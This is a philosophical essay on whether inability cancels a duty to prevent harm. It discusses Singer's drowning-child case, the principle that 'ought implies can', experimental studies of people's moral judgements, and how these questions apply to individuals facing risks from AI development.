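# Ability and the duty to prevent harm, with the case of individuals and AI development

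## Duty, ability and blame

A duty to prevent harm is a moral requirement to stop a harm that one is not causing. Most people accept some such duties, such as calling an ambulance for a stranger who has collapsed in the street. It is less clear how far these duties depend on ability, meaning what a person can bring about given their skill, knowledge, opportunity and means. Ability could be a condition of having the duty at all, it could determine how much a person owes, or it could be something people have a duty to acquire. These possibilities matter most for harms so large that hardly anyone can affect them alone, which plausibly include the risks from artificial intelligence (AI).

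The standard example is a child drowning in a shallow pond. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1972) argued that if he were walking past such a pond, he should wade in and pull the child out, since muddy clothes are trivial next to a death. He was writing in November 1971 about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. Donors had given about £65 million, but keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million. Singer thought people in rich countries who gave nothing were in much the same position as someone who walks past the drowning child.

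The principle behind the example is Singer's claim that "if it is in our power to prevent something bad from happening" without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A sacrifice is comparable if it involves causing something else just as bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a good of similar weight. Under a more moderate version, people have no such duty if they would have to give up anything morally significant at all. Singer preferred the strong version, under which people should keep giving until a further gift would cause them or their dependents as much suffering as it relieved. He offered the moderate version to show that following even the weaker principle would change how most people in rich countries live. He used "obligation" to mean only what a person ought to do, and concluded that giving to famine relief is an obligation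 rather than optional generosity.

Most of Singer's argument is about how much people must sacrifice to help others. He never defines "in our power", and his pond example hardly requires a definition, because almost any adult can wade into shallow water. Ability also comes up when he discusses distance. He denies that distance matters in itself, but allows that it may once have justified helping the local poor first, when people could do little for anyone far away. He argues that fast transport, instant communication and relief workers on the spot have changed that. So on his view, the duty to distant strangers grew because people became more able to help them. In a later postscript, he added that nobody has an obligation to give aid unless it is likely to do some good.

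### Four bystanders

Suppose the pond is deep. Now it matters who is standing on the bank.

A strong swimmer, like Singer's passer-by, can reach the child with little sacrifice, and she ought to. If a trained lifeguard is standing beside her, does he have a greater duty than she does? A greater duty might mean that he should go in first, that he should rescue more people over a lifetime, or that letting the child drown would be worse in his case. Singer's principle partly answers the question because it considers what a rescuer would sacrifice, and a weak swimmer would risk her life while a lifeguard would usually risk little. It is less clear whether skill adds anything to the duty once the risks are equal. Some philosophers think it does, and defend a capacity principle, on which responsibility for remedying a harm should go to people according to their capacity to remedy it.

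Someone who cannot swim seems to have no duty to swim out to a person who is drowning. The Alan Turing Institute's *The Scope and Horizon of Responsibility*, part of a course on responsible data science, uses this case to illustrate "ought implies can", the principle that nobody has a moral duty to do what they cannot do. It also gives the example of a person without medical training, who has no responsibility to save a dying patient who needs a doctor's skill and would act irresponsibly by attempting surgery, even with good intentions. Similarly, a non-swimmer who jumps in may leave the lifeguard with two people to save.

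But a non-swimmer can usually shout, throw a rope or run for help, and his inability to swim does not excuse failing to do those things. Inability is always inability to do a particular thing, though people easily slide from "I can't do that" to "I can't do anything". It is also disputable whether his inability means he never had a duty to swim, or only excuses him for not meeting it.

Suppose a man who cannot swim has looked after children beside this pond every summer for ten years, and has turned down free swimming lessons each time. When the child falls in, he is as helpless as any other non-swimmer, yet he may still seem to have done something wrong. If he has, the wrong seems to lie in his failure to learn during those years rather than in his failure to rescue the child, which would mean that he had a duty to become able to swim. It is much harder to believe that an office worker who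 lives nowhere near water and happened to be passing had the same duty. Nobody can prepare for every emergency, so if there are duties to acquire abilities, something has to explain who has them and for which abilities.

The last bystander is one of a hundred people on the bank. Singer asked whether he would be less obliged to save the child if he saw others, no further away, who had noticed and were doing nothing. He thought the suggestion absurd and called it "an ideal excuse for inactivity". He gave a fuller answer to a subtler version, which holds that if everyone in my circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, and I have no reason to give more than anyone else in my circumstances, so I need give only £5. Singer replied that the argument depends on a false condition, since not everyone will give £5, and a person who gives more will therefore prevent more suffering. He accepted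 that what others have already given matters, because it changes how much the refugees still need.

That reply works because each donor can do some good alone. Suppose instead that the child is stuck under a boat that takes twenty people to lift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes Virginia Held's example of strangers who watch an assault that none of them could stop alone. Held argued that the group can be morally responsible for failing to organise itself, since its members could have stopped the attack by cooperating. Violetta Igneski claims that when there is evidence that a group can prevent a harm, and its members know this or should know it, they have a duty as a group to prevent it. The encyclopedia entry cautions that the group may have stronger reason to address other harms, and that the demand may be unfair given what else its members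 have to do.

Even if Held and Igneski are right about groups, that leaves open what one person on the bank can do. She cannot lift the boat alone, but she can call on the others to help, and nineteen of them may or may not come. Singer's principle doesn't settle whether such a small and uncertain share of influence over the outcome counts as being able to prevent the harm, because "in our power" could mean my power or the power of all of us together.

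### Duty and blame

People often ask who is responsible in cases like these, and the word has at least two meanings that matter here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* distinguishes prospective responsibility, which covers a person's duties, from retrospective responsibility, which covers how others judge that person after the event. Many philosophers call these forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility. A ship's captain has a forward-looking responsibility to keep the ship safe. If it sinks, he also has a backward-looking responsibility to answer for the wreck.

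Blame is backward-looking, since to blame someone is to hold them at fault for what they did or failed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) distinguishes this from the looser sense in which a hurricane is to blame for a ruined harbour, which means only that the hurricane caused the damage. Some philosophers treat blame as a judgement about the wrongdoer, while others think it requires an emotion such as resentment, or some form of protest. One argument against the pure-judgement view is that a criminal can judge his partner's crime to be wrong without blaming her, and only admire her skill. Which account is right seems to matter little for questions about ability.

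Much more importantly, a person can breach a duty without deserving blame. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she was a cause of it, could practically have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen it. For others to be right to hold her to account, she must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. It would therefore be unfair to blame a swimmer for staying where she was if she saw splashing and reasonably took it for play, even though in one sense she ought to have gone in.

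People can also be blameworthy when they had no duty to act at the time. Aristotle counted drunkenness among the conditions that excuse, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we may still blame people for getting into such a condition. If a lifeguard is too drunk to stand when a child falls in, nearly everyone would blame him. But the blame may be entirely for the drinking, so it doesn't show that he has a duty, at that moment, to make a swim he cannot make. Ordinary remarks about what people should have done can therefore be ambiguous. "He should have saved her" could mean that he had a duty to save her even though he was unable to, or it could express anger that he got drunk three hours earlier.

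A person can also be responsible without being at fault. A customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase may have to pay for it, even though nobody thinks she is to blame. This kind of duty to make amends arises from the results of a person's own actions. The bystanders at the pond have caused no harm, so their case is about preventing harm rather than repairing it.

### Preventing a harm and not causing one

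Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's book defending this view, Blair gives the example that I may let a child drown if the rescue would kill me, but I may not push a child into a pond even if that is the only way to save my own life.

Others doubt that the distinction matters in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* opens with the best-known challenge, a pair of cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and inferred that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. One reply, from Warren Quinn, is that killing takes more to justify than letting die, but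 Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so they can be equally bad. That seems a good answer to this pair of cases, though it doesn't by itself show that the distinction holds in others.

Inability is more often a plausible excuse for failing to prevent harm than for causing it. A person can usually meet a duty not to cause harm by doing nothing, so "I couldn't help it" is rarely a defence. There are exceptions, such as a driver whose brakes have failed and who has to cling to a tree to stop a light vehicle rolling into a pedestrian, which may be far harder than throwing someone a life preserver. A duty to prevent harm requires an act that works, so it is nearly always fair to ask whether the person was able to do it. Anyone who is contributing to a harm, even slightly, may therefore face a stricter requirement than a bystander and have a weaker excuse.

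### Why the questions arise for AI

AI risk is the possibility of severe harm from AI systems. The harm could come from misuse, if someone used a system to help plan an attack; from an accident, if a system failed where people depended on it; or from a loss of human control, if a capable system acted in ways its makers did not intend and could not stop. People disagree a good deal about how likely the worst outcomes are, but less about who has the most influence. AI companies decide what to build and release, governments decide what the law allows, and most individuals have very little influence next to either. Individuals can still do research on making AI systems safer, take a job in an AI company or a regulator, or work on policy. People with other jobs can campaign, give money to organisations working on the problem, or choose which products to use and pay for. Singer listed several of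 these actions when he complained that people had not given to relief funds, written to their parliamentary representatives or demonstrated in the streets.

The four bystanders have rough counterparts in AI development. A safety researcher inside a leading company looks like the strong swimmer, and a voter with no technical training looks like one of the hundred. A student choosing a degree is like a non-swimmer who still has time to learn. At the pond, the child is already in the water, so any duty to learn to swim could only have applied earlier. If the worst harms from AI are some years off, people may have time to acquire an ability and then use it, and the duty to do so, if there is one, could apply to them now.

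The comparison with famine is also weaker because informed people dispute both how large the danger from AI is and what would reduce it. Singer allowed that some public issues need an expert assessment of the facts before anyone takes sides or acts. He denied that famine was one of them, because nobody disputed that people were starving or that others could do something about it. Knowledge is part of ability, so a person with money, time and goodwill may still be unable to reduce the danger from AI if they don't know which efforts would help and which would make things worse.

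People who work directly with AI can also be asked to do more than they are able to. Porter and colleagues suggest that a responsibility attached to someone's role should be achievable given that person's capabilities and the support available. They give the example of expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously, which is not achievable. A job title or closeness to the controls is therefore poor evidence that someone can change what happens. People without such a role may still be able to help, since donating and campaigning need no technical skill. But for most people outside the industry, it is uncertain whether anything they could do would have enough effect to matter.

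## Whether inability cancels a duty

People who say "I can't do anything about it, so it isn't my duty" rely on the principle that "ought implies can". Most philosophers accept it in some form, though a persistent minority reject it. Several teams have recently run experiments on whether non-philosophers accept it.

Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) state the principle that, for any person and any act, if the person ought to do the act, the person can do it. They name Kant, Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and Derek Parfit among its supporters, and note that most supporters think it follows from the concepts of "ought" and "can".

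In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) gives a more exact version. He holds that, as a matter of conceptual necessity, anyone who has an obligation at a given time has both the ability and the opportunity to fulfil it at that time. By ability he means the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge. By opportunity he means a situation that lets the person use them, since even a strong chess player can't beat someone who refuses to play. A person can have both and still be unlikely to succeed. The obligations he has in mind are "pro tanto", meaning that each has a real reason behind it, which other reasons may outweigh. Philosophers disagree about what else "can" might mean, but clear cases, such as a man whose legs are paralysed, are enough to test the principle.

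Suppose that in the morning I have a duty to keep an evening appointment in another city, and at noon I miss my flight. On Vranas's version, I have no duty in the afternoon to be there that evening, because I can no longer get there. But I did have the duty in the morning, and if I missed the flight through carelessness, the carelessness itself may have been a breach of duty.

The principle can also be stated in reverse, as the claim that someone who cannot do something has no duty to do it. The two forms are logically equivalent, but Gardner (2013), in *Reasons and Abilities*, points out that people who appeal to the principle today usually start from an inability and conclude that there is no duty, whereas Kant started from the duty and concluded that the person must have the ability. In one of the passages collected in Stern (2004), *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’?*, Kant reasons that if the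 moral law commands us to be better people now, we must be capable of being better. He would probably not have accepted someone's claim that they could not resist a temptation.

The forms are equivalent, so which way to argue depends on whether we are surer of the duty or of the inability. If a doctor has confirmed that a man's legs are paralysed, it would be absurd to reason that his legs must work because he ought to swim to the drowning child. But if a rich man says he can't give away a tenth of his income, it seems more reasonable to start from the duty and doubt the inability.

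Gardner also distinguishes several claims that share the same slogan. One is that a person has a duty to do something only if they can do it. A much broader one is that a person has any reason to do something only if they can do it. Someone might accept the first claim and reject the second. On that view, if I can't help people in need, I have no duty to help them, but their need may still give me a reason to.

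### Arguments for the principle

The most familiar argument is that inability excuses. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley, 2024) discusses David Copp's example of Aurelia, who would like to rescue a drowning man, but sharks would attack her and prevent the rescue. It seems clear that morality does not require Aurelia to rescue him, and "ought implies can" would explain why.

People need an excuse only when they have failed to do something they ought to have done, so Gardner concludes that someone who pleads inability as an excuse has conceded that, in one sense, she ought to have acted. Stern makes a similar point by separating judgements about people from judgements about acts. We can decline to criticise someone for an act they could not avoid and still hold that the act was wrong. So he thinks the unfairness of blaming people for what they can't control supports only "blame implies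 can", not the claim that nothing is right unless we are able to do it.

That seems correct, but it may not account for everything people feel about Aurelia. A swimmer who stays on the bank because she mistakes a drowning child's splashing for play should have done something, though she can plead ignorance. Aurelia, stuck on the beach, doesn't seem to have failed at anything. Still, that is only an intuition about one case, and anyone who thinks a duty can remain after the ability to fulfill it is gone will say that Aurelia did have a duty, but has a complete excuse because of the sharks.

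Apologies are similarly inconclusive. Suppose a careful driver skids on a wet road and injures someone. Critics of the principle say that his apology would be empty if he had no duty to avoid what he could not avoid. Vranas replies that "I'm sorry" can either admit wrongdoing or only express regret. A man who missed an appointment because he was unconscious in hospital, for example, may say he is sorry that his friend had to wait without admitting that he did anything wrong. Because of this ambiguity, the apologies that blameless people often make are weak evidence for either side.

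Another argument is that it would be pointless to demand the impossible. R. M. Hare imagined being driven onto the French coast by a gale. If he obviously has no control over where he lands, he can't seriously deliberate about whether to land in France, and Hare thought this also rules out asking whether he ought to. James Griffin goes further and argues that morality contains no norms beyond the limits of human capacity. He uses this against utilitarianism, which tells people to do whatever maximises everyone's welfare, because he thinks human beings can neither work out which actions do this nor care about everyone impartially.

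Stern replies that a standard nobody can meet may still have a point. Many people admire saints they know they could never imitate, and this admiration may change how they live. Stern also quotes a more general objection from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the principle's best-known critics, that a statement can be true even if there is no point in saying it, as may be the case when telling a dying man that he is dying.

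I find it hard to see how the argument survives this as a claim about every use of "ought".

The claim that inability cancels a duty is more convincing as a claim about advice. If someone asks what to do and an adviser's only answer is something she can't do, the adviser hasn't helped her.

Defenders can also ask what would limit our duties if inability didn't. Nobody has a duty to travel back in time and prevent slavery, and Bart Streumer argues that the best explanation is that nobody can. Critics reply that inability might cancel this duty and most others without cancelling all of them. That position is consistent, but they then have to explain why inability cancels some duties and not others.

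Vranas offers a stricter argument with three premises:

1. If a person has an obligation to do something, they have a reason to do it.
2. If a person has a reason to do something, doing it is one of their potential actions.
3. If something is one of a person's potential actions, they have the ability and the opportunity to do it.

It follows that people are obligated to do only what they can do. Few people would reject the first premise, and the third is true by definition, because Vranas uses "potential actions" to mean whatever the person can do. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise, which Vranas admits might be even more controversial than the principle itself. To support it, he argues that if a person had a reason to do whatever it would be good for her to do, then a mother whose baby lies in front of a train would have a reason to run faster than light,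 and someone under nuclear attack would have a reason to make the missile vanish by waving at it. Vranas thinks both claims are plainly false.

Gardner objects that a coward cannot face certain frightening situations but must still have a reason to face them, or failing to would not be cowardly. Vranas could answer that the coward is able to face them, in Vranas's sense of "able", because he has the skills and the physical capacity and lacks only the nerve. That answer protects the second premise, but it also means that the principle would not cancel the duties of many people who say "I can't". Vranas's argument makes clear what a critic must deny, but someone who thinks a paralysed man has a duty to save a child will probably also think he has a reason to.

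### Duties that seem to outlast the ability

The case against "ought implies can" starts from duties that seem to persist when they cannot be fulfilled. In an example that Vranas discusses, a debtor must repay a bank by nine o'clock, and a thief robs her at ten to nine. It seems odd to say that the thief has cancelled her duty to pay by nine. Michael Stocker imagined a man who ought to pick up broken glass from a path where children run barefoot. If some of the children lasso him and tie him to a tree, he can fairly complain that they are keeping him from something he ought to be doing. If "ought implies can" is true, that complaint makes little sense once he is tied up, because there is no longer anything he ought to do about the glass.

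Promises raise a related problem, which Julia Driver set out as three claims that can't all be true: (1) anyone who makes a promise acquires a duty to do what they promised, (2) people have duties to do only what they can do, and (3) people sometimes make promises they can't keep. Critics of the principle that duty requires ability reject the second claim. Its defenders can instead reject the first, as Cicero did when he held that promises don't bind when performance is impossible. Rejecting the first claim is less drastic than it sounds, because someone who promises the impossible may still have to warn the other person or make up for their loss.

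Vranas thinks that in these cases the duty expires when the person becomes unable to fulfil it, and that one or more new duties usually take its place. The debtor, for example, then has a duty to repay the bank as soon as she can, and perhaps to pay interest. Everyone agrees that the original duty expires at some point, because at one minute past nine nobody can have a duty to pay by nine. They disagree only about whether it expires at nine or at ten to nine.

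To show that duties can expire early, he describes a woman who promised to return a friend's rare book by nine but has lost it in a distant country. At half past eight she gets the chance to buy the only other copy, at a price she can easily afford, and her friend would be nearly as happy with it. She clearly ought to buy it and hand it over by nine. If her original duty were still in force, she would have a duty to give her friend both copies by nine, which seems wrong. So the original duty must already have expired.

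The force of the example may depend on how we describe the duty. If she owed the friend's own copy, Vranas seems to be right that a different duty has replaced the original one. If she owed her friend any copy of the book, the original duty has persisted, and she can still fulfil it. Neither description shows that anyone has a duty to do what they can't, so the example doesn't support the critic. But telling when one duty has replaced another is harder than Vranas's account suggests.

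Vranas is more persuasive about what we say to people who can't do what they promised. Suppose a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at nine calls her from a plane to Seattle at three minutes to nine. She may well say "But you ought to be here by nine!" But if he apologises and asks what he should do now, she will tell him to come back as soon as he can, not by nine. Vranas takes her first remark to express blame, or to say what would have been fitting. He adds that she could just as naturally say "You ought to be here" if the man called at one minute past nine, when the original duty has expired on anyone's view.

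Other objections appeal to cases where someone has to choose. A lifeguard sees two swimmers in trouble, too far apart for her to reach both. Whichever one she saves, she will feel that she has failed the other. Critics say this is because she had a duty to save both and could save only one. Defenders can reply that she had a duty to save one of them, and that she can grieve for the other without having broken a duty. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, quoted in *Ought Implies Can*, a page of quotations, wrote that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything they ought. If the lifeguard has a duty to save both, she will fall short whatever she does. Some people find that intolerable in a moral theory, while others think it accurately describes her situation.

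A more political objection is that the principle demeans disabled people. If having duties is part of having full moral standing, then removing duties from people who can do less seems to lower their standing. This looks like the weakest of the objections, because a person's standing as a moral agent depends on whether they can have duties at all, and losing one duty doesn't threaten that. A man who can't walk may have no duty to wade into a pond, but he still has duties to keep his word, tell the truth and shout for help.

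Defenders have a reply to each objection, so critics also argue from the cases taken together. They say a single simple explanation, that obligation doesn't entail ability, covers the debtor, the man tied to the tree, the impossible promise and the lifeguard's grief, whereas defenders need a separate explanation for each. They add that the principle is supposed to hold without exception, so one real counterexample would refute it, even if inability cancels most duties. Simplicity does count in the critics' favor, but Vranas explains most of these cases in much the same way, by saying that one duty has expired and another has replaced it, so the contrast is less stark than critics claim.

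### A weaker link in conversation

Sinnott-Armstrong offered a different explanation of why the principle seems true. He argued that "ought" only conversationally implies "can", in the way that speakers often convey more than their words strictly mean. If a guest says "I ate some of the biscuits", her host will assume she left a few, but she can add "in fact, I ate all of them" without contradicting herself. Similarly, someone told that he ought to be at the airport by six will assume the speaker thinks he can get there, since there would usually be no point in saying so otherwise. This assumption comes from the purpose of the conversation, so it could be false even if the "ought" is true.

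King (2017), in *‘Ought Implies Can’*, thinks this fails the usual tests for a conversational implication. Listeners should be able to work out the implied claim from what the speaker said, and speakers should be able to cancel it, as the guest did with the biscuits. King argues that neither is always possible with "ought" and "can". She also thinks that such accounts neglect the reversed form, which infers from inability that there is no duty. This seems a real difficulty, because someone alone on a beach, watching sharks circle a swimmer, may conclude that she has no duty to swim out without anyone having spoken. It is hard to see how a rule about conversation could explain her reasoning. Sinnott-Armstrong could say that the onlooker has confused having no duty with having a complete excuse, but that explanation no longer relies on conversation.

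### Different uses of "ought"

Bradley proposes that both sides are right about different uses of "ought". Many linguists think that "ought" depends on context, much as "tall" does. At 1.98 metres, Michael Jordan is tall for an ordinary person but not for a basketball player, so whether "Jordan is tall" is true depends on the conversation. On a standard account, "she ought to do it" means that she does it in the best of the possibilities under consideration, and the context determines which possibilities those are.

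Bradley distinguishes three uses of "ought". People may use it to deliberate or give advice, in which case they consider only what the person is able to do, so "ought implies can" is true. They may use it to express an ideal, in which case they also consider possibilities that the person can't bring about, and the principle fails. Or they may use it to praise or blame, in which case Bradley thinks the principle holds unless the person is to blame for being unable.

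Bradley tests this on a conversation that Vranas made up, in which a student goes to the cinema instead of writing a paper. Three minutes before the paper is due, the professor says that the student should hand it in on time. The remark is useless as advice, and Bradley thinks it would be false. It is true as a statement of what would ideally happen, and also as blame, because the student chose to go out. If the student had spent the month in a coma, the professor could still express the ideal, but blaming the student would be unreasonable. Similarly, Aurelia can truly say, watching from the beach, that she ought to save the man but can't get past the sharks, if she is regretting that the best outcome is out of reach. But it isn't true that she ought to save him if she is deciding what to do.

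This explains why sensible people have disagreed for so long and why each side's examples are convincing. Bradley accepts that it also means philosophers can't use "ought implies can" as a premise without saying which "ought" they mean.

A defender of the principle might accept nearly all of this and still say that duties require ability. Vranas points out that "everyone ought to be happy" doesn't give anyone a duty. If the ideal "ought" is like that, applying it to people who can't act doesn't show that they have duties they can't meet. Stern suggests a similar division between what is right and what is obligatory for us, and reads Kant as tying only the second to ability. The blaming "ought" is harder for the defender to explain, since it seems to imply that the student breached a duty. But the duty may have been to write the paper the night before, when he was able to.

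### What people say in experiments

Some philosophers have supported the principle by claiming that nearly everyone finds it obvious. Buckwalter and Turri (2015) tested that claim in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, using eight experiments with people recruited online in the United States.

In one experiment based on the drowning child case, researchers divided 160 participants into four groups. They all read about Michael, who is alone in a secluded part of a park when a small girl falls into a pond. He can swim fast enough to save her in one version, but a sudden paralysis in his legs prevents him in the other. Participants then chose among four statements, which covered every combination of whether Michael was obligated to save her and whether he could. The statements concerned moral obligation for half the participants and legal obligation for the other half.

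Of those who read about the able man and answered the moral question, 83% said he was morally obligated to save the girl and able to do so. Of those who read about the paralysed man, 78% said he was morally obligated but unable. Participants blamed the paralysed man less, however. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, they rated the statement that the man deserved blame for the girl's death 4.05 on average when he was able to save her and 2.03 when he was paralysed.

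The legal question was included to check that participants weren't attributing obligations indiscriminately. When Michael was paralysed, 74% said that he had no legal obligation and was unable to help, which suggests that they were distinguishing between law and morality. It is weaker evidence about how inability affects legal duties, because 61% thought that even the able man had no legal obligation to save her.

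The other experiments rule out some simple explanations. When Michael had been paralysed since birth, 95% of participants still said that he ought to save the girl and was unable to, so they were not thinking of a duty he had before his legs gave way. When the question used the word "duty", the figure was 85%. In another experiment, 93% said that a lifeguard who could reach only one of two drowning swimmers still had a duty to rescue both, and participants strongly disagreed that she deserved blame for the death. In a third, a man had promised to collect someone from the airport but was in a serious car accident. Of the participants asked about obligation, 85% said that he was obligated but unable, while 97% of a separate group asked about blame said that he was unable and not blameworthy.

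Buckwalter and Turri conclude that ordinary morality rejects "ought implies can". They say it may accept "blame implies can" instead, but describe the evidence for this as preliminary. They suggest that philosophers who find "ought implies can" obvious may have wanted to excuse people who failed through no fault of their own, and ended up denying that those people had a duty at all.

The results for psychological inability were less clear. When the man who had promised the airport lift had depression, only 32% of participants agreed that he was literally unable to go, even though the story stated that he was psychologically unable. Participants also blamed him much more than the man in the car accident (average ratings of 4.49 and 1.95). The researchers connect this with the stigma attached to mental illness. Of the 13 people who accepted that he was literally unable, 12 still thought he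 was obligated, but that is a very small group.

Another team, Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), found that fault affects whether people judge that someone ought to do something he can't do. *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* reported three experiments about promises. Buckwalter describes one of them in *Ability, Responsibility, and Global Justice*. Brown promises to meet his friend Adams at the cinema for a six o'clock film. The trip takes him fifteen minutes by car or thirty by bicycle, and the cinema admits nobody after the film starts. In one version, Brown sets off at a quarter to six by car, and the car breaks down five minutes later. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to see the film and deliberately waits at home until it is too late.

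In both versions, participants strongly disagreed that Brown could get there by six. They tended to agree that he ought to get there if he had deliberately waited, and to disagree if his car had broken down. Judgements about what he ought to do rose and fell with judgements about blame, but did not correlate with judgements about what he could do. Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the researchers, defended the result in the Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant’s ‘ought implies can’ principle* (2016). "A lot of people think that's not fair", he said, "but I think that's the way morality is."

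These findings count against the principle as a description of how people talk, but they don't fit well with Buckwalter and Turri's. Brown, whose car broke down, is very similar to the man whose accident stopped him driving to the airport. Both made a promise, and neither is at fault. Yet most participants thought the man in the accident was still obligated, while they tended to deny that Brown ought to get to the cinema. The difference may arise because Buckwalter and Turri made people choose among combined statements about obligation and ability, whereas the other team asked for separate ratings. Another possible explanation is that "he is obligated" may suggest only that he made a promise, while "he ought to get there by six" sounds more like a demand.

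The form of the question can't be the whole explanation, though. Moti Mizrahi described a professor who has an appointment with a student but gets locked in a classroom, and asked separately whether she could keep the appointment and whether she ought to. Participants said she couldn't but ought to, even though getting locked in was hardly her fault.

Other studies, by Miklos Kurthy, Holly Lawford-Smith and Paulo Sousa in 2017 and by Michael Hannon, support the opposite conclusion, that ordinary morality accepts the principle. Buckwalter describes the evidence against the principle as overwhelming, but his review covers only English speakers, and he calls for work in other cultures. "Overwhelming" seems too strong, because published studies point both ways and small changes of wording may change the answer.

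In a 2017 paper on description and encouragement in moral judgement, John Turri tested an explanation that would reconcile some of this. He proposed that people use "ought" both to describe someone's responsibilities and to encourage them to act, and that only the encouragement depends on ability. On this view, it makes sense to describe the paralysed man as responsible for saving the girl, but not to urge him to do it. Turri's experiments supported the proposal, which resembles Bradley's, although Turri's descriptive "ought" is about responsibilities and not only about ideals.

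Even if most people do reject the principle, it could still be true. Vranas thinks the connection between "ought" and "can" takes some thought to see, so people might deny it without noticing that they are committed to it. Participants may also have been expressing an ideal. In one version of the pond story, no human could have swum fast enough to save the girl, and 95% still said that Michael ought to save her. It is hard to believe that nearly all of them thought morality required him to outswim every human being, and more likely that many meant it would be best if someone saved her. That can't explain everything, since most participants gave the same answer when the question was about a duty. But the experiments are better evidence against the claim that everyone finds the principle obvious than against the principle itself. Defenders of the principle now need an argument like Vranas's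 and can't just appeal to common sense.

### "I cannot stop an AI catastrophe, so I owe nothing"

Almost nobody can prevent an AI catastrophe alone, and this might seem to mean that almost nobody has a duty to do anything about it. The argument is that people have duties to do only what they can do. I can't stop an AI catastrophe, so I have no duty to stop one, and therefore I have no duty to do anything about it.

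If "ought implies can" is true, the argument holds up to its last step. Onora O'Neill says much the same about world hunger, that individuals can no more have an obligation to solve it than to grow wings and fly. But the last step doesn't follow, because the principle removes a duty only when the person can't do what that duty requires. Someone who can't stop a catastrophe may still be able to report a dangerous fault, give money to a research group or write to a member of parliament. If she can, she would need a different argument to show that she has no duty to do any of these.

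The lifeguard with two drowning swimmers can't save both, so on Vranas's view she has no duty to save both. Inferring that she may let both drown would clearly be the same mistake. Similarly, a debtor who owes £100 and has only £60 can't pay in full today, but that is no reason to pay nothing.

This doesn't yet show that anyone has a duty to do a part. "Ought implies can" only limits duties, so the duty has to come from somewhere else. Singer's moderate principle would supply one whenever a person could prevent something bad without giving up anything morally significant. On Vranas's account of expired duties, the reasons behind the original duty usually support another duty that the person can fulfil. If the reason to stop a catastrophe is that it would kill people, that is also a reason to make it less likely or less deadly.

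Doing part of a task is sometimes worthless. Someone who can build only half a bridge has no duty to build half, unless others will finish it. Some of a person's efforts on AI may likewise achieve too little to matter. But if a researcher finds and fixes a fault that would have let a system help with an attack, her work was worth doing even if other systems remain dangerous.

The inference from "I can't stop an AI catastrophe" to "I have no duty to act" is no better if inability doesn't cancel a duty. Critics could then say that everyone has a duty to stop the catastrophe, including people who can't, and that most of them are blameless for failing. A person who accepted this would still have to decide what to do, and she could still write a letter, donate or report a fault. If she has no duty to do any of these, it must be because they would demand too much of her or do too little good, and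 her inability to stop the catastrophe doesn't show either.

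## What counts as being able, and whether one must become able

People who say they can't prevent a harm may lack the skill, lack the opportunity to use it, or have both but fail to bring themselves to act. Whether such an obstacle cancels their duty depends on whether it counts as inability, and sometimes on whether they could have removed it earlier or could still remove it.

### Skill, opportunity and means

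The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares two equally well-trained tennis players. One is at the service line with a racquet and a ball, while the other has no racquet and is miles from a court. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability, because nothing prevents her from serving.

A duty to act at once seems to require the specific ability. A lifeguard on holiday two hundred miles inland isn't failing a child drowning at the coast, however well he swims. His general ability may still affect what he should do later, since he can choose whether to work on a beach next summer.

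The second tennis player has no court, so she lacks the opportunity to serve, and no racquet, so she lacks the means. People who want to prevent harm from AI can lack either one. An engineer who could find dangerous faults in an AI system lacks the opportunity if the company that owns it won't let her examine it. A student with a place on a suitable course lacks the means if he can't pay the fees. Neither can solve the problem by practising, and both may need someone else's help.

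A person can also know how to do something without being able to do it. A retired ski instructor who is no longer fit enough for the slopes still seems to know how to ski. Philosophers dispute whether his knowledge is a kind of ability. The dispute may not matter much for questions about duty, because his knowledge clearly gives him the specific ability to teach others.

Unlike luck, skill usually takes practice to acquire and keep, and it gives a person some control over the result. Someone who has rolled a six was able to roll one in a weak sense, but she had at most a duty to roll the die, and it would be absurd to say she had a duty to roll a six.

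### The chance of success if one tries

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, suggest that an act is feasible for someone if that person would have a reasonable chance of success on trying. Mere possibility is too weak a test of ability. Logic and the laws of nature allow a person with no medical training to complete a delicate brain operation through a long run of luck, but nobody would say that he can do it. Likelihood is also the wrong test, as their example of a lazy father shows. He will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper and miss his daughter's hockey game, but he could easily go, and his going is unlikely only because he is unlikely to try.

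Some invented figures illustrate the difference. If nobody succeeds without trying, the chance that a person will do something is the chance that they try multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they try. Suppose the father has a 1% chance of trying to get to the game and would certainly succeed, while the amateur surgeon will certainly try to operate and has a 1% chance of succeeding. Each has a 1% chance overall, but only the father's action is feasible.

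It is less clear how high a chance counts as reasonable. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, assumes at least 50% for simplicity, but accepts that the right figure could be higher or lower.

Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith use two tests, which lets them avoid choosing a figure. An act passes the first, a yes-or-no test, if it doesn't conflict with a "hard" constraint, such as a law of logic or physics, which nobody can overcome. The second test is graded and compares how likely acts are to succeed if people try them, given "soft" constraints such as economic conditions or political culture, which people can sometimes change. Amateur brain surgery, for example, passes the first test but does very badly on the second.

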